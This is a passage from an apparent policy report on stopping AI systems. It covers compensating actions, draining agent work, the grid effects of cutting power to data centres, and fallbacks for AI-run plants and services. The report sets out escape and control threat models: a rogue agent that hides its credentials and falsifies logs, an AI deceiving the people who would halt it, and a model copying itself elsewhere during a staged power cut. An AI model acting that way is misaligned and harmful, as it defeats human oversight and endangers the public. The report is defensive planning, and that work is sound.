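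The best compensating action sometimes limits the harm from the original action without reversing it. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI research model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password for software, in a public code repository. Cancelling the token makes every copy useless, whereas deleting it from the repository would leave any copies that other people had made.

Only a program with access to the accounts concerned can carry out compensating actions. If officials halt an agent by cancelling all its passwords and keys, they may also remove the quickest means of recalling a payment. Companies can avoid this by giving a separate, simpler program its own credentials and a list of what the agent has done. The agent must not be able to edit that list, because an agent that has gone wrong might omit actions or record them falsely.

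Restarting a program can also repeat an action. If a program stops after sending a payment order but before receiving the bank's confirmation, it has no record after the restart of whether the payment went through. Sending the order again may pay the supplier twice. The usual fix is to attach a unique reference number to each order, so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The program must save the number before it sends the order, or the halt will erase the number too.

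### Letting work finish before the stop

Engineers usually drain a server before taking it out of service. They send it no new work, wait for the current work to finish and then switch it off. An agent can stop in much the same way. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases in batches of 200. Each batch takes 40 seconds, and for 10 of those seconds the records exist only in memory. A halt at a random moment has a one-in-four chance of leaving 200 customers' records in neither database. Waiting for the batch to finish takes at most 40 seconds and avoids the problem.

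A service is harder to drain when its tasks are longer. A 90-minute deadline, like the one reported in June, gives a chatbot enough time to finish a reply. But if agents are working on six-hour jobs that began at random times, only a quarter of the jobs will finish within 90 minutes. The rest need points at which they can stop cleanly with their progress saved. If every job reaches such a point at least once every ten minutes, the service can drain in ten minutes, however long the jobs are.

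Draining makes sense only if the remaining work is worth finishing. If the agent is copying the wrong customers' records, another 40 seconds lets it copy more of them. If it is sending customers' details to a thief, somebody should cut its network connection immediately and accept 200 missing records, because the company can probably recover those from a backup but cannot recall the stolen details.

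When people distrust the model but still trust the program, they can stop the model's output and let the program finish the current batch under a fixed rule, such as permission to write those 200 records to the new database and do nothing else. This needs no further decisions from the model. Staff can then save the logs, carry out any compensating actions, cancel the agent's credentials and shut down its server. If the program itself may be compromised, staff have to cancel the credentials first, and people with their own access have to repair the half-finished work.

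## Cutting electricity to data centres, and what it does to the grid

AI needs electricity to run, but disconnecting a data centre from the grid can leave its AI running and still disturb other customers' supply. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, that would trip in an emergency and cut power to the internet and so to AI. Officials would more probably ask a utility to disconnect a data centre. Data centres have batteries and generators for when they lose grid power, and a grid has only seconds to adjust when a very large customer disconnects.

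### When officials would want to cut the power

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI at short notice. They consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware and exclude threats to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

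In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, where companies rent space. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of its access, and it feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

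The paper ranks the possible responses as a ladder and puts the power cut last, as the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Response | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the agent | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | The developer shuts down the model | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
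| 4 | The data-centre operator shuts down the site | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Officials compel network companies to disconnect it | They miss one connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | The utility cuts the grid supply | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could make several of the first five responses fail at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. Officials would then be much more likely to reach the last step than if the failures were independent. If each of the five responses independently failed one time in five, all five would fail together only once in 3,125 times.

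The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Finding the agent is hard partly because running a model takes much less computing than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. If the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and order a power cut, the cut is unlikely to work.

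Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that grid disconnection is "at best a weak backstop". They also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry it out.

A utility can disconnect a building but not one tenant's machines inside it. If a hospital that the agent is attacking also rents space there, a successful power cut would stop the hospital's software along with the agent.

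### Backup power keeps the AI running

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they were cut off from the grid. Northern Virginia has an unusually dense cluster of data centres. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that a substation fire there in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how data centres' backup power works. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. When the grid supply fails, the computers keep running because batteries take over at once and power them until a generator, usually a diesel, starts. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries.

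After that, fuel limits how long the site can run. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre needs about 25,000 litres an hour. Two days' supply would fill 40 30,000-litre road tankers. The site can run much longer if deliveries continue, so officials who cut the grid supply would also have to stop the tankers.

American officials already move data centres on to backup power to free up electricity for other customers. During a winter storm in early 2026, the energy secretary authorised two grid operators and a utility to tell data centres and other large customers to turn on their generators (Luke and Harrison, 2026). The Energy Department gave data centres similar instructions during a July heatwave, according to Hale (2026) in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. The data centres carry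 on working during these measures. If a utility disconnected a rogue AI's data centre, the effect would at first be much the same.

Some new sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one research firm is tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, so cutting off the gas to such a site would not necessarily stop it.

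To make a power cut effective, somebody has to stop the generators and isolate the batteries, which normally requires the operator's help. An operator willing to help can shut down the computers directly, so officials may have turned to the utility because the operator would not help. Breakers fitted to the computing equipment itself, which is closer to Rosenfeld's idea, would cut off backup power as well. They would need careful design, because if many of them tripped together, the grid would lose a great deal of load at once.

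### Why a sudden loss of load speeds up the grid

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators must always supply as much as customers are using. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step with the grid's alternating current. The current's frequency is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz, in Europe and 60 hertz in North America.

If a large customer disappears, the turbines still receive as much steam or water as before. The surplus energy makes them spin faster, and the frequency rises. If a power station fails, the machines slow down and the frequency falls. The spinning machines' kinetic energy, the energy stored in their motion, determines how fast this happens at first:

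*initial rate of frequency change = nominal frequency × power imbalance ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)*

Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 100 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy (one gigawatt-second is a gigawatt supplied for one second) and suddenly loses 1.5 gigawatts of load. Its frequency starts to rise at 50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 100) = 0.375 hertz per second.

The 2 appears because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. In one second the surplus adds 1.5 gigawatt-seconds, or 1.5 per cent of the stored energy. That raises the machines' speed by about half that percentage, 0.75 per cent, which lifts the grid's frequency about 0.375 hertz above 50 hertz.

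A larger grid has more spinning machines, so its frequency rises more slowly after the same loss of demand. With twenty times the kinetic energy, it rises at a twentieth of the rate. The table gives the initial rate of rise, in hertz per second, for three 50-hertz grids.

| Load lost at once | 100 gigawatt-seconds | 500 gigawatt-seconds | 2,000 gigawatt-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
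| 1,500 MW | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| 3,800 MW | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.048 |

The formula describes only the first moments, because automatic controls called governors soon reduce the flow of steam or water, which slows the rise in frequency. If nothing responded, the smallest grid in the table would reach 51.5 hertz four seconds after losing 1,500 megawatts of demand. European rules generally require power stations to stay connected up to that level. Power Magazine notes that generators already running at their minimum output cannot reduce it further. A sudden loss is therefore harder to absorb when demand is low, because more generators are near their minimum.

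Above the limit, power stations may trip to protect themselves, and the generation lost may exceed the surplus. If 3,000 megawatts of generation trips in response to a surplus of 1,500, the grid is suddenly 1,500 megawatts short.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, also rises when load disappears, because the lines carry less power. Excessive voltage can damage equipment or cause it to disconnect.

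### What happened when Virginia's data centres left the grid

A power-line fault in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 showed what abruptly cutting electricity to data centres would do to the grid. At about 7 p.m., a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried to reconnect the line three times at each end, and the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection worked as designed.

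About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load then left the grid, although no utility had disconnected any of it. NERC found that many data centres counted the dips, and that a typical setting switched a site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off at that moment. That load stayed off for hours because someone has to reconnect sites with this setting by hand.

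The grid easily absorbed the change in frequency. Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which links most of the eastern United States and Canada. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled back in about four minutes. In the smallest grid in the table, the frequency would rise by 0.047 hertz in an eighth of a second. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off equipment that boosts voltage.

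Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 data centres were involved. Its headline overstates the danger, since NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that threatened the grid. NERC was concerned that operators had not expected so much load to disconnect at once, and that a future loss could be larger.

According to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the grid's voltage enough to make another group, using 1,099 megawatts, disconnect too. PJM's load fell by a net 3,800 megawatts or so, the largest such event it has had.

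PJM's operators turned down generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine of the 30 minutes allowed, with no significant loss of reliability. This is good evidence that a large grid can survive suddenly losing several thousand megawatts of demand on a summer morning, when PJM was supplying nearly 100,000. It is weaker evidence for a small grid, or for a night when demand is low. The second wave also shows that if an official orders 3,000 megawatts of demand disconnected, the actual drop may be 4,000.

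The effect of a deliberate cut therefore depends largely on its size. Disconnecting one 50-megawatt building would have little effect on a grid like PJM's. But if a model runs in dozens of large data centres, cutting power to all of them to stop it could cause a larger loss than the one in July 2026.

Reconnecting the load is also risky, because if all 1,260 megawatts returned at once, the frequency would initially fall as fast as it would rise when that load left. NERC therefore advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect. At 60 megawatts a minute, for example, the Virginia load would take 21 minutes to return, and generators could increase their output to match.

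### Warnings and rules for large computing loads

NERC issued its first formal alert about large loads in September 2025, after several disturbances. Existing planning studies had not predicted the losses (NERC, 2026). Replies to the alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and other computing loads.

NERC followed it on 4 May 2026 with NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert of a higher level that lists seven "essential actions". Several of them would also help anyone planning a shutdown:

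- Planners should study how much computing load could plausibly disappear together, and tell the operators who balance supply and demand.
- They should collect each site's fastest expected rise and fall in power use, and the conditions under which it will reconnect.
- Grid companies should test new sites at full load and no load where possible, and install recorders that capture how they behave in a disturbance.
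- Grid operators should set up direct communication with computing sites so that they can issue instructions in an emergency.

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions it calls for. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the matter is urgent because load losses and power swings happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

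On 16 July, six days before the record loss in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads and submit the first of them by the end of 2026. PJM does not expect requirements for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, until 2027. Those requirements should make accidental losses rarer, but they will not reduce the effect of a deliberate cut on the grid, because a site cannot stay connected once its own supply breaker opens.

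### Why nobody can pause a grid

A power grid cannot be paused safely the way a car can be parked or a program's progress saved. Its supply and demand must balance from moment to moment or it breaks down, and recovery can be slow, as Spain and Portugal recently experienced.

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, in a blackout that had nothing to do with data centres. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025) quotes investigators as calling it Europe's most severe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's final report that attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including power oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that rapidly cut their output or disconnected.

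The blackout began with excess voltage, which a sudden loss of load can also cause. It was the first in Europe to have this cause, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026). Power stations disconnect when voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. But some of them help hold the voltage down while connected, so each disconnection can raise it further and cause others to disconnect. Power Peak Digest reports sudden trips of more than 2.5 gigawatts of wind and solar generation. The grid was then short of power, and the usual emergency remedy, disconnecting customers, tends to raise the voltage further.

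Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists protection settings among the blackout's root causes. Disconnecting puts a power station's own equipment in a safe state, but when many stations disconnect within seconds, they can bring down the grid, much as robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets when each stopped as a precaution.

Restoring the grid took most of a day because most power stations need outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators begin with a "black start", using the few stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones. Each supplies nearby lines and a few customers, forming a small electrical island. Operators add load in blocks small enough for the island's generators, because a larger block would make the island collapse. To join two islands, they match the frequencies and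 voltages and close the connection when the two currents are in step. Neighbouring countries can also supply power across the border.

| Local time in Spain | Time since the blackout | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3:30 p.m. | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 12:22 a.m. | Nearly 12 hours | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
| 4:00 a.m. | 15½ hours | All of Spain's transmission substations energised |
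| 7:00 a.m. | 18½ hours | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand restored |

The first two rows come from Power Peak Digest and the last two from Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. The last two stages are three hours apart because substations can be live before every customer has power.

Some early black starts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Digital Substation describes mandatory tests every three years, or after major changes to protection, as essential preparation for the next blackout.

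A power cut aimed at AI would do more harm than good if it caused a blackout like this one, because homes, trains and traffic signals would lose power immediately while the data centres' own generators kept the AI running.

### Reducing the load in stages

Grid operators can avoid most of the transition risk by removing the load gradually. Suppose officials want to disconnect 1,500 megawatts of data centres from a grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. If the sites leave in fifteen steps of 100 megawatts, two minutes apart, the whole reduction takes 28 minutes. Frequency initially rises by only 0.025 hertz per second after each step, and operators can turn down generation and adjust the voltage before the next one.

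The AI could also use those 28 minutes to copy itself elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 13 minutes. Officials should therefore try to have the site's network connections cut before reducing the power, even though they may miss one. They could also start with the building where the agent is running and leave buildings that only might hold a copy until last.

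An abrupt cut may still be right when the AI could do serious harm within minutes and the load is small enough for the grid to absorb. NERC's request that planners study simultaneous losses should help, because an operator who knows that the grid can safely lose 800 megawatts can tell officials immediately instead of leaving them to guess.

The same caution applies to halts that leave the power on, because idle chips use much less electricity. Mark Nitzberg's proposal, in which chips stop unless they receive a message every minute, could idle every AI chip in a country within about a minute. If those chips were using 5,000 megawatts and fell to a fifth of that, the grid would lose 4,000 megawatts of demand, more than in the Virginia event of July 2026. Designers could reduce the shock by having each chip wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it stops, but this would slow the halt.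 For a single rogue agent, stopping only the chips that run it would avoid the problem.

Grid operators are already planning gentler ways to take data centres off the grid when power is short. ZURB's newsletter *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a PJM plan to curtail large data centres from June 2027, with notice and payment. The same channels could be used for a staged halt, but only if sites were ordered to stop computing. Sites ordered only to leave the grid would switch to their generators and keep computing.

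### The power cut as a last resort

These problems are reasons to make cutting the power a last resort, but not to rule it out. The earlier steps mostly depend on software, credentials and monitoring that a capable AI might subvert. Opening a breaker by hand and shutting off fuel to the backup generators doesn't depend on any of them, and the computers stop once the backup power runs out, whatever the model is doing.

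A local power cut also compares well with the measures that might replace it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. The United States might conceivably carry out each of them quickly and alone. Vermeer describes their side effects but does not quantify them.

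One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid suffered massive damage. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the detonations would cripple the communications and power that people needed to fight whatever remained of the AI.

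Another option is to shut down the internet. Industrial controls, finance, public safety and military operations all depend on it, and Vermeer expects "massive economic harm" without long preparation. A complete shutdown is unlikely because data can take many alternative routes. Disabling DNS, the internet's address directory, would take about a day to have its full effect because many computers keep copies of its records. An AI could also bypass DNS by using numerical addresses directly. At best, the shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

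The last option is to release other AI programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it. This would do less physical damage, but the new programs might also escape control. Vermeer notes that if they had a kill switch, the rogue AI could exploit it.

Vermeer leaves power cuts to data centres out of the analysis because they are local, but says that authorities who can identify the target might, for example, cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region rather than use a nuclear pulse. The need to identify the target also limits the Brown scenario, because a power cut is useful against an AI in a known place but much less useful against one that has already spread.

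A government that wants to keep the option of cutting power to data centres has to do most of the work beforehand. For each large site, officials would need to know how much load the grid can lose at once, where the generators and batteries are, who delivers the fuel, and which other tenants provide services that people can't safely lose. They would also need an agreed rate for reconnecting the site, and someone with the authority to keep it disconnected until the AI is gone.

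## Plants and public services that AI helps to run: switching to a fallback

Cutting the power to a data centre also takes the AI away from every plant and public service that uses it remotely. A refinery or a water company may want to switch off its own AI, perhaps because the outputs have become erratic, while keeping its pumps and furnaces going. A person or another system then has to take over the work, and how hard that is depends on how much of it the AI was doing.

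### How much of a plant AI controls

Simple controllers still handle most of the control in industrial plants. The most common type, the PID controller, compares a measurement such as a liquid level with a target and moves a valve to reduce the difference. A large plant has hundreds of them inside its distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers and screens that operators use. Some plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the PID controllers' targets. The safety instrumented system can shut down the plant regardless of what any of these systems are doing.

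AI mostly works in the upper layer, alongside advanced process control. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation for the control-equipment maker Yokogawa, describes a mining company with more than 30 sites. The company has 3,000 basic controllers, 1,500 that switch equipment on and off, and only 100 advanced ones, some of which use neural networks. If all 100 failed together, most of the others could keep working to their existing targets. Chai also cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 68 per cent of manufacturers had started to use AI but only 16 per cent had met their goals for it. Use has probably grown since then.

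Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three uses of AI in plant control. The right-hand column of the table shows what each use means for switching the AI off.

| What the AI does | What happens when it is off |
|---|---|
| Suggests targets to an operator | The operator carries on without the suggestions |
| Sets the targets of ordinary controllers | The controllers keep working towards the last targets until someone changes them |
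| Moves the valves itself | A person or another controller has to move them |

Only the last use leaves part of the plant without a controller. It is still rare, but several companies have adopted it since 2022.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented example of direct control is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from other processes supplies much of the energy, and steam supplies the rest. Rain or snow can cool the column suddenly and upset the balance. Operators set two waste-heat valves by hand because the plant had tried and failed to automate them with advanced process control.

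Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning program on a simulator of the plant. Engineers compared its choices with past operating data and checked how it would have responded to earlier problems. Operators then entered its recommended valve positions by hand, which let them judge its choices before it had any direct control. When engineers connected it to the valves, they kept the plant's existing interlocks and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. It ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the owner had formally adopted it after almost a year of further operation. According to Chai, it has cut steam use by 40 per cent.

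Staff can switch the AI off at any time. One of them says in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". But in normal operation a person had to adjust these two valves, because every earlier attempt to automate them had failed. The fallback therefore depends on the operators' skill, supported by the ordinary controllers and interlocks.

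During the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls were a good sign that they were watching closely and ready to take over, but an operator who has to ask permission may lose valuable minutes. Staff also say that the AI can work both valves at once, which a person cannot. Someone who takes over while it is doing so may inherit a combination of settings that nobody at the plant would have chosen.

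Experienced operators no longer have to control the column by hand day and night, which Yokogawa counts as a safety benefit because it reduces their workload and prevents errors. That is probably true in ordinary running. But manual control also gave operators practice, and one who joined the team after 2022 may hardly ever have set the valves by hand.

### What other systems revert to

Google had an easier fallback when it gave AI control of the cooling in its data centres. In 2016, staff applied settings that the AI recommended. In 2018, Google let the AI change the settings itself every five minutes, with the local control system first checking each change against safety limits. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned control to the automatic rules that had run the cooling before. The main loss was efficiency. Google reported that the AI cut the energy used for cooling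 by about 30 per cent, so returning to the old rules meant using roughly 40 per cent more than with the AI.

Two more recent systems are larger than the one at Yokkaichi. At the ENEOS refinery in Kawasaki, AI has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). It monitors 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches between crude oils. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's AI agents jointly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that they have cut the unit's use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, by 10 to 15 per cent. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce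 major AI milestone* adds that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

| System | What the AI controls | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment | The earlier automatic rules |
| Yokkaichi, 2022 | Two waste-heat valves | Operators, using the ordinary control system |
| Kawasaki, 2024 | 13 valves on a crude oil unit | Not stated in the announcement |
| Fadhili, 2025 | Acid gas removal | Not stated by Engineer Live |

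The reports on Fadhili emphasise that the plant's interlocks and safety functions remain in place. These can stop the unit safely but cannot keep it producing gas. Operators presumably can, since they are still there and the AI has only reduced how often they intervene.

The same is presumably true at Kawasaki, where people ran the unit until 2024. But ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives a falling number of experienced operators as a reason for developing the system, and describes the goal as running plants independently of human skill. If the company succeeds, it will have fewer people who could take over from the AI. It would then need another automatic controller, or a plan to shut the unit down whenever the AI fails.

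### Freezing the settings, backing off or handing over

Engineers already have standard ways to deal with the loss of an advanced controller. A watchdog timer detects when the controller's signals stop, and the plant's control system switches to a mode chosen beforehand. The system can keep the last settings, move to more conservative ones or hand control to an operator. The choice matters most when the AI has been running the plant close to a limit.

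Suppose a distillation column floods when more than 100 tonnes of vapour an hour rise through it. The vapour then holds up the liquid that should be running down, so the column stops separating its products and the pressure may rise. Operators working by hand keep the flow at about 85 tonnes an hour. The AI adjusts the valves continually and can hold it at 95, which yields more product. Somebody switches off the AI while the waste heat from another unit is increasing. Without any adjustment, that heat would raise the flow by 1 tonne an hour every ten minutes.

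If the valves freeze at their current settings, the flow reaches 100 tonnes and the column floods in 50 minutes. With steady waste heat, the same settings might have worked all day. Freezing is a reasonable first response because it causes no sudden change, but it is safe only while conditions stay close to what they were.

Moving the valves to preset positions that give 80 tonnes an hour would allow more than three hours before flooding. But the move itself disturbs the column. If the heat drops at once, 15 tonnes an hour less liquid boils off, while liquid keeps running down into the base of the column at the same rate as before. If the base has room for another 3 tonnes, it fills in 12 minutes unless a controller draws more off at the bottom. Lowering the heat and the feed together, and gradually, avoids this.

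An operator can respond to things that the preset positions don't allow for, such as a sticking valve, but needs time to understand the situation. If that takes 20 minutes with the valves frozen, the flow has reached 97 tonnes and the operator has half an hour left. If it takes an hour, the column has already flooded. The safest sequence for this column is therefore to freeze the valves briefly, let a simple program reduce the heat and feed together, and hand control to the operator once the column is well away from its limit.

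The same arithmetic can tell engineers how close to the limit the AI may run in the first place:

*distance from the limit > fastest likely drift × time needed to take over*

At a drift of 1 tonne an hour every ten minutes, a crew that needs 30 minutes to take over requires a margin of 3 tonnes an hour, so the AI can run at up to 97. If the crew is out of practice and needs two hours, the margin must be 12 and the AI can run at only 88. That is barely more than the 85 the operators manage by hand, so much of the AI's benefit depends on the crew staying in practice. The plant could still rely on its safety instrumented system to trip the column before it becomes dangerous, but it would then lose production and face the risk of restarting.

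### When many organisations lose the same software

A column can shut down if its fallback fails, but hospitals, emergency call centres and water companies have to keep going. If they all depend on one provider, many of them may lose the same AI at once. The closest precedent is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, though that involved ordinary software, not the withdrawal of an AI model.

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. On 19 July it sent out a faulty update that made the computers crash. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download a correction. Technicians often had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and encrypted machines first needed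 a recovery key.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them were in airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand. In England, many family doctors lost access to their patients' electronic records and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Part of each service kept going because the staff still knew how to work without computers and had the patients or passengers in front of them. But the work was much slower, and doctors without electronic records could not look up a patient's allergies.

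CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows software was running again after six days. Some customers still had problems after repairing their computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, long after most of its competitors had recovered. Its staff had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or 20 hours for 500 people. The software that assigns crews to flights then could not keep up with the number of changes, so Delta had trouble matching its available crews and aircraft.

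A withdrawn AI model should be easier to restore, because the provider can turn it back on from its own servers without anyone visiting each customer. But CrowdStrike wanted its customers running again as soon as possible, while an official who has halted a dangerous model may want it to stay off for weeks. Workarounds that are good enough for two days may not work for that long, because paper notes pile up, tired staff make more mistakes, and somebody eventually has to copy everything into the computers.

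### How long people can do without a service

The time available to get a fallback working is the tolerable outage time, which for a stored supply such as water is the period before the store runs out:

*tolerable outage time = usable storage ÷ (demand − supply from other sources)*

Suppose a city uses 300,000 cubic metres of water a day. Desalination plants make 180,000 of this from seawater, and wells supply the other 120,000. The reservoirs hold 200,000. If the desalination plants stop, the reservoirs can cover the shortfall for 200,000 ÷ 180,000 days, or about 27 hours. If rationing cuts demand to 210,000 cubic metres a day, the shortfall drops to 90,000 and the reservoirs last about 53 hours.

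The plants may also take days to recover, as in Perez's scenario of an AI agent that diverts their electricity. The table assumes that they produce nothing for a day after somebody halts the agent and then regain a quarter of their output each day.

| Reservoir contents, in cubic metres | Rationing starts at once | Rationing starts after a day | No rationing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent is halted | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
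| One day later | 110,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Two days later | 65,000 | Empty after about 11 more hours | Empty after about 4 more hours |

With prompt rationing, the reservoirs never fall below 65,000 cubic metres, but they run empty if officials wait one day to see whether rationing is necessary. The reservoirs also drain while officials decide whether to halt the agent, because the plants are already down.

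Perez adds that a population supplied by desalination has no fallback while that capacity is missing, and cites a real stoppage in Israel as evidence that the scenario is not completely hypothetical. On Saturday 29 August 2026, microscopic algae made the seawater off Israel's southern coast so cloudy that desalination plants stopped. According to Xinhua's *Most Israeli desalination plants shut down due to turbid seawater* (2026), five of the six plants on the Mediterranean coast were down the following Tuesday. They had restarted overnight but had to stop again. The national cyber authority ruled out an attack, and there is no sign that AI was involved.

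Israel's fallback was to draw more water from wells and from the Sea of Galilee, a freshwater lake (Turgeman, 2026, *'Once-in-30-years phenomenon'*). Authorities also cut the least urgent uses first. They stopped watering public gardens and supplied less fresh water to farms in the south (Gordon and Curiel, 2026, *Tel Aviv curbs water use as most Israeli desalination plants remain shut*), and Tel Aviv restricted beach showers. Farmers warned that vegetables and fruit close to harvest could be lost, so irrigation that could wait for some days in winter was much more urgent in September.

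Several neighbourhoods in Jerusalem went without water for long periods, although the energy minister said the country had enough. A national reserve is little use to a household if the pipes and pumps cannot deliver it. A tolerable outage time calculated for a whole country can therefore be much too long for some of its people.

The stoppage also lasted longer than some people expected. On 2 September the minister called the crisis nearly over, with three of the five plants partly running. More than three weeks later, Globes' *Desalination plant shutdown exposes precarious reserves* (2026) reported that the cloudiness seemed to be fading only then, and that the stoppage had exposed how precarious the groundwater and the lake had become. Curiel's *Desalination crisis explained* (2026) had earlier reported experts' warnings of a deeper weakness in the water system. Wells and lakes refill slowly,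 so a country that uses them in one emergency may have less water in reserve for the next.

### Switching to a weaker model

Under one proposal, regulators would require AI companies to keep an older or weaker model ready and switch customers to it when they withdraw the main one. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider a similar measure when they write its rules. Suppose a bank uses a model to look for signs of a cyberattack, and the provider learns that copies of that model may be helping attackers. The provider would reformat the bank's requests and send them to the older model, and the bank would put more human analysts on duty until the danger had passed.

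Switching to an older model would keep many services going with little effort from the customers. The provider could often use the same chips, since older models tend to need fewer of them, and the switch could take minutes. It would not work if officials had halted the chips themselves or cut the data centre's power, so at least some of the fallback capacity would have to be at another site.

A weaker model also makes more mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort 500 alarms a day, and the main model misjudges one in 1,000 while an older fallback model misjudges one in 100. Switching to the older model would take the hospital from one mistake every two days to five a day. Nurses may catch five mistakes if they know to expect them, but probably not if they have learned to trust the system completely. Hospitals would need to test the older model on their own alarms beforehand and decide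 how many extra staff to call in.

The other difficulty is deciding which models to trust. A weaker model is less able to plan an attack or hide its intentions. But it may have learned some of the same faults as the stronger model from similar training data, and if an intruder has broken into the provider's computers, both models may be compromised.

### Proving that people can run a plant without AI

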